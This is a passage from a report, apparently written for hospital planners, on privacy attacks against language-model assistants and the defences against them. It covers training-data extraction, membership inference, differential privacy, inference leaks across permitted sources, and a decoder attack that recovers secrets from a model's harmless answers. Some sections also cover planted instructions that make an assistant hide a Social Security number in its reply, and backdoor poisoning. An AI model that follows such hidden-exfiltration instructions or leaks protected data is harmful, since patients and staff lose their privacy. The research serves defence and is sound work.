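AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

Here μ₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation for models trained on the record, μ₀ and s₀ are the corresponding values for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ₁ = 3, μ₀ = 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is about 0.92.

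Most earlier studies reported one average risk for a whole dataset. Knolle and colleagues instead trained 200 diagnostic models on random subsets of patients from each of seven medical datasets to calculate the risk to each patient. On average, the attack's accuracy was close to that of guessing, but for a small group of patients it was nearly perfect.

The risk rose with model size. On a set of skin images, no records had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a much larger model that also diagnosed better. Rare cases were often the most exposed. In a set of mammograms, findings that suggested cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset.

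For some emergency patients, the attack still worked well when the attacker had only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs instead of the full record. Federated learning offers no protection, because the attack targets the finished model.

### Membership tests that only tell two datasets apart

To test membership inference on a language model, researchers compare texts that were in its training data with texts that weren't. If the two groups also differ in some other way, the test may detect only that difference. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles about events before a model's training cutoff as the training texts and articles about later events as the others, so anyone can sort many of them by their dates without using the model.

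Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, built a classifier that used only which words each text contained and reached an AUC of 0.97 on WikiMIA without querying the language model. Maricato was following Das and colleagues (2025), who had found that such "blind" classifiers beat the best membership attacks on eight benchmarks. The blind classifier's AUC fell to 0.65 on a benchmark that used a single random split to separate texts in the training data from texts left out of it. Adding the strongest signal from the language model's output raised the AUC by 0.009, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

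This criticism undermines many reports of successful attacks, but it doesn't show that models keep their training data private. It also doesn't apply to the main results of Knolle and colleagues, who compared models trained with and without the same record. It may apply to their separate attack, which achieved AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65 on two public X-ray models. For each model, the X-rays used in training came from different hospitals than those that weren't, so some of the attack's success may reflect differences between hospitals. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a real attacker would encounter the same differences.

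A hospital that pays for a privacy test should ask how the tester chose the records outside the training data, and how well a classifier with no access to the model scored on the same records.

### Training-data extraction

Memorisation means that a model's parameters contain some form of a training text, and extraction means that the model reproduces it. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

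The standard test requires access to the training data:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from it.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens.
3. Check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

An attacker without the training data can sample many answers and search the web for matching text. Short matches prove little because common phrases recur by chance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, compared new articles with older datasets and found no shared passage longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. To be safe, they set the threshold for a match at twice that length, 50 tokens or about 37 words.

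In an ordinary test of ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues found that only 0.02% of the output belonged to copied passages of that length. They then developed an attack, specific to that model, that extracted more than 10,000 different training passages for $200. Some contained contact details and other personal information about dozens of people. Training ChatGPT to behave as an assistant had made it much less likely to output memorised text, but had not removed that text from the model.

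Later chatbots have also reproduced long passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 77% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. After bypassing safeguards, they recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

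How readily a model reproduces a bestseller is a poor guide to whether it will leak a patient's letter, because the bestseller is copied and quoted all over the web. According to research cited in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), repetition, model size and the length of the text that the attacker supplies all strongly affect memorisation. But *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare applications, warns that rare and unusual text is especially vulnerable, and cites studies in which medical models reproduced patients' details.

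#### A disputed result

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another 2026 paper, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper considers the method invalid. It counted matches as short as five words, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that often included the book's own phrases. The experimenters also generated about 100 times as much text as the book contained, which made chance matches more likely. They ran no control to measure how many matches would have occurred without memorisation.

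Cooper, who helped develop competing measures, accepts that the paper also found genuine copies hundreds of words long, and agrees that fine-tuning can expose text a model memorised earlier. The hospital should therefore test its assistant for extraction after fine-tuning, since a test of the downloaded model might miss text that fine-tuning would expose.

#### What an average hides

Maricato tested whether models would reveal email addresses and phone numbers from 500 documents in the Pile, a public training dataset. For each document, Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number, sampled 32 continuations and looked for an exact match. As a control, Maricato put unrelated text in front and excluded any document whose address or number still appeared.

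A model with 6.9 billion parameters revealed the details from 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%), while a model with 410 million parameters revealed them from 5.6%. In the larger model, the rate was 36% for code and similar text and 12% for ordinary prose. Sampling had added almost nothing to the average membership score, although it could extract exact contact details from particular documents.

The study is a single-author preprint and covers only open models. The attacker also had to know the text that came before the address or number. At the hospital, someone who had seen one appointment letter might be able to reconstruct much of another.

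### Removing personal identifiers

The easiest defence is to use software that finds and masks names, addresses and numbers before training. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) warn in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that such software is imperfect, partly because what identifies someone depends on the context. They also cite research in which models trained on cleaned text remained vulnerable to privacy attacks.

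Masking names did little to protect the people in Wen and Li's interview transcripts, because other details can still identify a person. For example, everyone in a village would recognize the farmer who lost a hand at the village fair, even if a sentence about him left out his name.

The hospital may not need real patients in its training examples, because an invented patient works just as well for teaching the assistant to explain a diagnosis. Staff could find the examples that draw on letters and rewrite them, which takes time but leaves no real record to extract. They would have to repeat this check every month, because an answer that quotes a patient's letter can enter the retraining data if a user rates it.

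### Deduplication and near-copies

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so many developers delete repeated text. Some remove nearly identical documents, and others also remove passages of 50 or more tokens that appear word for word elsewhere. This usually also makes training more efficient, but leaves many near-copies behind.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much near-copies contribute to memorisation. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens and added altered copies to the training data of small language models. They then calculated how many exact copies, for each near-copy, would have made membership inference equally successful. A value of 0.5 means that two near-copies have the effect of one exact copy.

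| How the copy differs from the original | Effect compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Rewritten by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

The first two rows give the range across four models, and the other rows come from one model. The models mainly memorized shared words rather than shared meaning. Randomly replacing 15 in every 100 tokens damaged the meaning, but the value was still 0.43, higher than for either rewrite.

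Shilov and colleagues call this effect mosaic memory, because a model can piece together a passage from similar ones. In Imperial's account, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba gives the example of colleagues who each ask a chatbot for help with a different part of one confidential project. At the hospital, several nurses might ask about the same patient in slightly different words. If their conversations were used in the monthly retraining, deduplication could leave all of them in.

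Near-copies are common in web data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a large dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Even after deleting passages that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original, about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits would remain. These are estimates from a scan of 5% of the dataset. The researchers chose passages that appeared very often, so most text would have far fewer near-copies.

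Maricato compared two models with 2.8 billion parameters and found no measurable benefit from deduplication. The model trained on the original Pile revealed 12.8% of the documents' contact details, and the model trained on a deduplicated version revealed 14.0%. This is weak evidence against deduplication, because the test could have missed a reduction of a few percentage points, and the second model went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Nasr and colleagues also found no reduction in this family of models, but their comparison has the same weakness.

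*Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier study by the Imperial team, found that almost 30% of the duplicated passages in the Pile also had a near-copy that differed by at most four tokens. Deduplication is still worth doing because it takes little effort, but the hospital shouldn't count on it to protect any particular patient.

### Differential privacy and the protected unit

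Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one part of the data. That part, called the protected unit, might be a passage, a record or everything about one patient. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one unit. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

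So adding or removing one unit can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The number ε is the privacy budget.

The definition also limits membership inference. The share of training records that an attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. The table assumes that δ is too small to matter and that half of the tested records were in the training data.

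| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy of membership guesses | Highest share of training records identified at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the differential privacy guarantee rules out almost nothing, although actual attacks may succeed much less often than it allows. The guarantee holds for any attack and any other data in the training set, so an attacker can't exceed its limits by planting poisoned data to make a patient's record easier to detect.

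The value of δ also matters, because a procedure that published one of the hospital's 50,000 records at random would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000. A δ well below one divided by the number of records rules out such a procedure, although the usual private training method doesn't fail in this way.

A privacy guarantee for each record can be too weak to protect a patient who has several. Knolle and colleagues trained models with record-level privacy and found that, at ε = 1, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the limit for one record allowed. This didn't break the guarantee, because for a patient with k records the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. With five records and ε = 1, the factor is about 148 instead of 2.7.

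To protect each patient rather than each record, the hospital must treat all examples about one patient as a single unit. It therefore needs to label each example with a code unique to the patient before removing the names, or nobody will know which examples belong together.

### How private training works

The usual method of private training changes how the model learns from each batch of examples:

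1. Choose a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. Calculate each example's gradient, which is the change to the parameters that the example calls for.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that are larger than a fixed limit.
4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the model.
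6. Calculate the total privacy loss so far, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

If the limit is 1 and an unusual patient's example produces a gradient of size 5, step 3 multiplies that gradient by 0.2. The noise in step 4 then makes it hard to tell whether the example was in the batch. The model is more likely to learn patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same.

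Clipping limits how much each protected unit can influence an update, so if the protected unit is a patient, the hospital must combine all of that patient's examples in a batch before step 3. Each monthly retraining on the same examples uses more of the privacy budget.

Large batches help because they spread the noise over more examples. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained privately from the start. Its batches averaged about 518,000 sequences of text, more than ten times the number of examples in the hospital's entire dataset. A small dataset makes it harder to add enough noise without losing useful detail, although fine-tuning an existing model takes far less learning than training one from scratch.

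Knolle and colleagues cite research in which private training reduced accuracy very little, and in their own experiments it lowered the risk of membership inference. But Knolle said in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted it.

### What VaultGemma protects and what it costs

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Setting δ aside, it limits how much one sequence can change the probability of any training outcome to a factor of e², about 7. Google could include the same document up to seven times in the training data, and the guarantee counts each copy of a sequence separately. For seven copies, the limit rises to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. A fact that appears in many different documents gets even less protection.

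The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer Google model of similar size without private training, and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The first three rows come from Google. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average FactScore, the share of statements in a model's text that a reference source supports. All figures are percentages.

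| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google estimates that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy accounts for only part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also used an older training recipe. But VaultGemma gets so many facts wrong that a hospital could hardly accept it as an assistant.

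Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about one million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing its output with the next 50. Google found no exact copies and none within 10% of the original, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount. If the passages were a random sample, finding none is compatible with a memorisation rate of up to about three per million. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 13 billion sequences, so the test alone couldn't rule out tens of thousands of memorised ones.

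VaultGemma's guarantee covers only the text that Google used for pretraining, so ordinary fine-tuning on the hospital's examples could still expose its patients. The hospital would do better to choose a more capable model and fine-tune it privately. That would protect the hospital's own examples but not anything the model had memorised in pretraining.

### How little the guarantee limits poisoning

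Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because its guarantee covers a poisoned sample like any other unit of data. One poisoned sample can multiply the probability of training a model with a backdoor by at most e^ε. For k poisoned samples, the limit is e^(kε), the same as for a patient with k records.

Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing a certain harmful behaviour, and ε is 2. One poisoned sample can raise that chance to at most 0.7%, two to at most 5.5%, and three to at most 40%. With four, the formula gives a limit of almost 300%, so it no longer constrains the probability.

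In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. For that many documents, the factor is at least e^500, a number with more than 200 digits. To keep the factor below 3, the hospital would need an ε of about 0.004, which would probably require too much noise for the model to learn anything useful.

Clipping and noise may still weaken an attack in practice, but the hospital would have to measure the effect for each attack. Partition-and-vote training can give a classifier a much better guarantee against poisoning, which covered about 55 planted samples in the earlier example, but this training doesn't limit membership inference.

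### Testing a guarantee with planted records

Private training is easy to get wrong. A programmer might clip the average gradient instead of each example's, and the model would still train normally. Testers can look for such mistakes with canaries, which are invented records that they add to the training data:

1. Write a set of canaries, such as fictional patients with made-up phone numbers.
2. Flip a coin for each canary and add it to the training data only if the coin lands heads.
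3. Train the model as usual.
4. Use membership inference to guess which canaries were in the data.
5. Compare the number of correct guesses with the highest number that the guarantee allows.

Shilov and colleagues used the same coin-flip design to measure the effect of near-copies. Because the canaries are chosen at random for the training data, a blind classifier would get only half of them right on average.

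Suppose the hospital claims ε = 1 with a negligible δ and tests 1,000 canaries. The guarantee allows an average of at most 731 correct guesses. If the tester gets 800 right, luck is a very unlikely explanation, so the hospital should look for a mistake in the code or the privacy calculation. If the tester gets 600 right, the result is compatible with the claim but doesn't confirm it. The result shows with 95% confidence that the true ε is at least about 0.3, and a better attack might show that it is higher.

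The canaries must match the protected unit. If the hospital claims to protect whole patients, each fictional patient needs several records, and one coin flip should decide whether to include all of that patient's records in the training data or none of them. Some canaries should be unusual, because rare records tend to be the most exposed.

Canaries are also useful without private training, since they show how much the model leaks under the attacks tested. But *An integrated evaluation framework for synthetic clinical data in severely imbalanced settings* warns that such tests can't guarantee anything about future attacks.

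About 500 of the 1,000 canaries would go into the hospital's training data, making up about 1% of it, and the assistant might repeat them to users. The hospital should therefore run the test on a separate copy of the model, or at least keep treatments and doses out of the canaries.

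## Limiting what an assistant reveals from documents and conversations

Private training limits what a model reveals about its training data. It doesn't protect the documents that the hospital's assistant retrieves, because those go into the context, the text the model reads before it writes an answer. Access rules can keep restricted documents out of the context, but *Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough when a model can draw conclusions that don't appear in any source.

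### Three permitted sources and one diagnosis

Suppose a ward manager asks the assistant whether a certain nurse could take an extra shift on a Thursday in June. The assistant searches everything the manager may read and finds three relevant sources:

- The rota shows that the nurse was off on six Thursdays, each three weeks apart.
- The room bookings show a private treatment room reserved on the same days for an unnamed member of staff.
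- The pharmacy orders show one dose of a breast cancer drug going to that room each time.

A manager needs the rota to plan shifts, the bookings to find free rooms and the orders to check spending. No document links a nurse on the rota to an illness, but an assistant using all three could reply that she is probably unavailable because she has cancer treatment every third Thursday.

The inference would be fairly reliable. If each of 400 other employees independently had a 30% chance of being off on any Thursday, the expected number who missed all six by coincidence would be 400 × 0.3⁶, or about 0.3. However, a part-time nurse who never works on Thursdays would also fit, and the assistant could attribute the diagnosis to the wrong person.

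This is the mosaic effect, except that the assistant combines the pieces for a manager who never asked about anyone's health. The assistant might also reveal the illness without stating it, for example by suggesting that the nurse stay away from infectious patients. To detect such leaks, *InferPriv* (2026) uses a second model to guess the sensitive fact from the assistant's reply alone.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, measured how often a model states such a conclusion during an ordinary task. They invented 288 histories in which a secret can be inferred only by combining several conversations. For example, a user might mention an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another, and a directory later shows that the code means counselling at a named clinic. The final task never required the secret, and they instructed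 the model not to volunteer private facts.

With the full history in its context, the model stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts in 22.9% of cases. With six memory systems, which store notes and retrieve at most five of them, the rate was 5.9% to 13.9%. The system with the lowest rate retrieved all the necessary facts in only 60% of trials. When the facts were present, the model disclosed the secret in 11% to 14% of answers across all six systems, so the lowest rate was due more to missing facts than to the model withholding the secret. The model also completed at most about a fifth of the tasks, and a more capable assistant might behave differently.

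### Checking rights before the search

Ordinary software, rather than the model, should decide what the assistant can read for each user:

1. Identify the user and their current role.
2. Exclude every document that the role doesn't permit them to open.
3. Search the remaining documents and pass the relevant passages to the model.

The software must check permissions before it searches, because a model that has read a forbidden document may reveal it even when told not to. When records link to one another, the software has to repeat the check at every link, as one system in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does. Otherwise, a ward summary that the manager is allowed to read could lead the assistant to a restricted letter from occupational health.

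A language model enforces permissions less reliably than a permissions table. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a model-based filter that enforced roles with 85% accuracy on synthetic data, which its developers considered promising but not yet ready for deployment. The hospital can test its own check by requesting documents from accounts that aren't allowed to see them. *Securing the Agent* (2026) uses 300 such requests per configuration and counts a leak whenever the search returns at least one unauthorised passage.

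A perfect check would still not protect the nurse, because the manager may read all three sources.

### Separating data and shrinking the context

The hospital could prevent the assistant from searching the rota, room bookings and pharmacy orders together to answer one question. It could also remove the details that connect them. Monthly totals would let the manager check pharmacy spending without showing which drug went to which room on which day. Yang and colleagues found that removing shared identifiers and similar clues could change whether an answer stated the secret, even when all the individual facts they checked remained visible. A filter that only looks for sensitive facts would miss those clues.

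The model should then receive only what the task requires. For the manager's question, scheduling software could give the model the fact that the nurse is unavailable but not her past absences. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) tested an extreme version in which the model received only harmless descriptions of documents, such as their length and topic. This prevented detailed leaks, but the model could no longer answer questions about the documents' contents.

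Earlier conversation also takes up space in the context. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026) reports that keeping the full history instead of clearing it multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9 in models that used retrieval. The study tested small, older models for disclosure of training data, so the figures may not apply to patients' letters in a current assistant. Clearing the history between unrelated tasks is still an easy precaution.

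When several assistants work together, their shared memory needs checking as well as their messages. In *PiSAs* (2026), adding private and shared memory reduced inappropriate disclosures in messages from 9.9% to 6.4% under the strictest privacy instructions. But violations of the rules on what each assistant could see rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, because the private information had moved into memory.

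Separating the sources doesn't stop a manager from asking about each one in turn and combining the answers. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that a smaller context may still contain enough to infer the secret.

### Tracking what a user has learned

To block a harmful combination spread over several questions, the hospital needs a record of earlier answers. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this kind of leak with an attacker who questioned several assistants, each holding a different table. In one example, names, purchases and insurance claims together reveal that a man with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one. To make the test hard for the defenders, the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask. The 119 scenarios included both harmful and harmless combinations.

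The table gives results for two of the three models they tested as defenders. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Harmful blocked, Qwen3-32B | Harmless completed, Qwen3-32B | Harmful blocked, GPT-5 | Harmless completed, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant reasons about its own data | 31 | 69 | 71 | 64 |
| It also has a list of sensitive combinations and past queries | 30 | 64 | 92 | 64 |
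| It also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 89 | 57 | 94 | 62 |
| Assistants share their histories, and any one can block an answer | 87 | 70 | 88 | 66 |

With the first defence, Qwen3-32B stopped 31% of the harmful combinations, but 31% of the harmless ones also failed, so it showed no ability to tell them apart. Some of the attacks counted as blocked may have failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. Sharing histories blocked most harmful combinations without reducing success on harmless ones. For the hospital, this supports keeping a single record of what each user has learned from the rota, bookings and pharmacy orders, instead of a separate log for each system. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that limiting what each assistant leaks doesn't adequately limit what a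 chain of them leaks.

Ordinary software can enforce a limit on cumulative disclosure. In *PlanTwin*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that lets a remote model plan work on private files without seeing their contents. Each file or other object has a disclosure budget that limits how much the system reveals about it over several turns. They acknowledge that the remote model may still infer something from how the objects are connected.

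A budget for each employee would be harder to apply. The pharmacy orders don't name the nurse, so the software couldn't count them against her budget. The hospital could instead block combinations of categories, so an account that has received someone's absence dates can't also get dated pharmacy orders. This rule should apply to questions about every employee, because refusing only when a colleague was ill would reveal the illness.

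#### Repeated questions and colluding accounts

A limit on questions slows repeated attempts to extract information. The assistant can also return a stored answer when a user repeats a question. But a user can avoid the stored answer by rewording the question, and some attacks need very few attempts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a guard that reduced the copying of long passages from retrieved documents to zero. An attacker who adapted each question to the previous answers still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with only three questions. Few users would accept a limit low enough to prevent that.

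Tracking each user separately also fails when users cooperate. The manager could ask about the rota while a colleague asks about pharmacy orders, and neither account would show a suspicious combination. Patil and colleagues tested only one attacker at a time. The hospital could apply one shared budget to all accounts, but one person's routine questions might prevent another from getting information they need.

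### Secrets that affect ordinary answers

Suppose the hospital puts a door code in the assistant's context and tells the model never to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on eight proprietary models. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the secret number. But their answers to harmless requests, such as one for a list of random numbers, contained clues to it.

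The researchers attribute this to suppression, a model's tendency to avoid the number it is protecting. If a model's long lists of random two-digit numbers keep leaving out 47, the secret may be 47. The attack has three steps:

1. Give the public version of the same model many invented secrets, with instructions to protect them.
2. Collect its answers to harmless requests and train a smaller model, called a decoder, to predict the secret from an answer.
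3. Send similar requests to the victim's assistant and run the decoder on its replies.

The attacker sees only the text of the answers, but must know which model the victim uses and how long the secret is. Training a decoder for two-digit secrets took as few as 4,000 queries, which cost about $54 with Claude Opus 4.6. The most successful attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. The victim can't see these training queries, and the attacker can reuse the decoder against other users of that model. The four-digit attack required only one query per digit to the victim's assistant, so limiting the number of questions would hardly hinder it.

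With the most revealing requests, the researchers recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at least 94% of the digits from three other models. They recovered four-digit secrets exactly in 82% of cases from Claude Opus 4.6, the highest rate for any model, and in 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two of the eight models leaked no measurable information about four-digit secrets.

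Stronger instructions sometimes made the leak worse. With a long, formal secrecy policy, the decoder correctly identified 64% of the digits in Claude Opus 4.6's two-digit secrets. With a one-line instruction, it identified 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. The decoder had been trained with a third instruction, under which it scored 43%. Testing it under a different instruction may explain part of the fall to 5%, but not the rise to 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every instruction.

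Fairoze and colleagues didn't test defences that an operator could add, such as altering the answers or making them all the same length. The hospital's safest option is to keep the code out of the context. If the assistant needs to verify a code, ordinary software can compare it with the right one and return only "yes" or "no".

In another test, the attacker sent a personal assistant instructions to hide a US Social Security number in an ordinary-looking feature of its reply. The attack recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simple filter might have caught the number in the 69 trials where Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote it openly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it openly.

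#### Stories and short jokes

Words can leak in a similar way. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word still influenced the stories, though it never appeared in them. One model whose secret was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

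A second model then read two stories and chose the one written with a given secret word. For five of the seven models, it was right 64% to 79% of the time, versus 50% by chance. When the writer was instructed to avoid everything associated with the word, the story often became noticeably unlike the word. For Claude Opus 4.6, the guesser was then right only 25% of the time, so an attacker who reversed each choice would be right 75% of the time. The stronger instruction did make the exact word much harder to name, and correct answers fell from 45 of 210 stories to 2.

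Short jokes revealed almost nothing about the secret, with guesses right 46% to 55% of the time, because several models told the same stock joke regardless of what the secret was. This suggests that the hospital should use fixed formats for sensitive subjects. If an answer about shifts can only be "available" or "unavailable", there is little room for hints about the reason.

Giving the model a decoy word to think about reduced correct guesses for Llama 4 from 79% to 51%, but didn't work for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

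### Training a model to respect access rules

Developers can also train a model to withhold information from people who have no right to it. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on about 31,000 correct responses to requests for employee records. They tested it on 10,500 questions about invented companies, where only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department were allowed to see a record.

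| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All questions handled correctly | 55% | 77% |
| Unauthorised requests handled correctly | 15% | 57% |
| Requests from users who lied handled correctly | 1% | 34% |
| Supervisors' legitimate requests handled correctly | 92% | 89% |
| General reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 77% | 68% |

The training helped considerably, but the model still mishandled about two-thirds of the requests from users who lied. A check before retrieval doesn't depend on the model detecting the lie, so training is better used as an additional safeguard.

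Fazlija and colleagues also prove that no access rule can prevent inferences from facts the user is allowed to see. If job titles strongly predict salaries, anyone who knows an employee's title can make a good guess at their pay. If a drug treats only one disease, a user who can see the prescription can infer the diagnosis even when it is hidden.

Other training teaches models to judge whether a fact suits the task. *It Takes Two* (2026) tested such training on a benchmark called CIMemories. After 48 tasks, a model without this training had inappropriately disclosed about 26% of the personal facts at least once, while a trained version stayed below 5%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that much of the benchmark's published data lacks labels and that many of its memories make sense only alongside others. The improvement is therefore more informative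 than the exact rates.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined a single assistant that combined information from several tools. Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little, and training reduced leaks but didn't eliminate them.

Later training can undo this progress. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful could make it add private details where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The hospital's monthly retraining could have the same effect if users rate more detailed answers higher, so the hospital should repeat its privacy tests after each update.

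### Testing the hospital's own assistant

None of the experiments above measured leaks from an assistant in everyday use at an organisation. Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and found that only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Most evaluations used general question-answering data and attackers who didn't adapt. One filter that blocked English attempts to extract documents let through 17.5% of attempts in Swahili.

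The hospital could test its assistant by adding two invented nurses to copies of its systems. Both would have the same absences, but only one would have room bookings and pharmacy orders that matched them. Testers with managers' accounts would ask ordinary questions about shifts, first in one conversation and then across several conversations and accounts. A second model would read the answers and guess which nurse was ill. If the second model was right much more than half the time over many pairs, the assistant would be leaking the illness, even if its answers never mentioned it.

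The tests should continue after launch if the assistant keeps memories. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that violations became more frequent as memories accumulated, even without an attacker, so an assistant that passes in its first week could fail a few months later.

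## Publishing usage statistics and summaries safely

The hospital group already publishes counts of questions per hospital and topic. Suppose it also wants to publish short descriptions of what patients ask about, so that other hospitals can learn from them. To write these, employees would have to read thousands of private chats. A language model could read the chats and write the descriptions instead, but the group would have to make sure that the descriptions don't expose anyone.

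### How Anthropic summarises conversations

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built a system for this purpose. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each chat and writes a short description of it, such as what the user wanted, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
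3. The system drops any cluster that contains too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A model reads sample chats from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again with instructions to leave out private information.
5. Another model checks the summaries, and the system removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a hospital could afford something similar.

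Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 employees. They thought a mathematical guarantee of privacy would be difficult to give for free text, so they relied on several layers of protection, any of which could fail. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no clusters with private information.

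The audit measured only accidental leaks. It was also small. If the clusters averaged 50 conversations, it covered only about 100 summaries, and finding no private information in 100 summaries is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3%.

Anthropic (2026) announced in August that it had renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Three outside research groups had used it that spring to study about 250,000 conversations each. They received only the aggregated results. Anthropic has since published those results, so anyone can now search them for traces of a particular person.

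### Summaries that quote the chats

The easiest way to describe a cluster is to quote a typical chat from it. To measure how often this exposes private details, Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, generated 3,000 short conversations on 24 topics and planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other recognisable strings at a rate of 60%. When the summaries quoted representative chats, planted strings appeared in 50 of the 52 summaries whose clusters contained any.

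The leak looks much smaller as a share of the planted strings, since 51 of 1,835 appeared (2.8%). A hospital that reported only this percentage could miss that nearly every published summary exposed somebody.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and used software to mask anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted string. These changes stopped all the measured leaks and reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

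Mehta didn't test the two measures separately, but masking probably accounted for most of the reduction in leaks. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings. If they were the same clusters as before, at least 30 of them had leaked in the first run, so the minimum cluster size alone would not have protected them. The masking software had been given the format of the planted strings, so the test doesn't show how well masking would work on a rare illness or an unusual job described in ordinary words.

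Mehta recommends never using quotations in public reports. The hospital could list the main topics of each cluster instead.

### Enforcing a minimum group size

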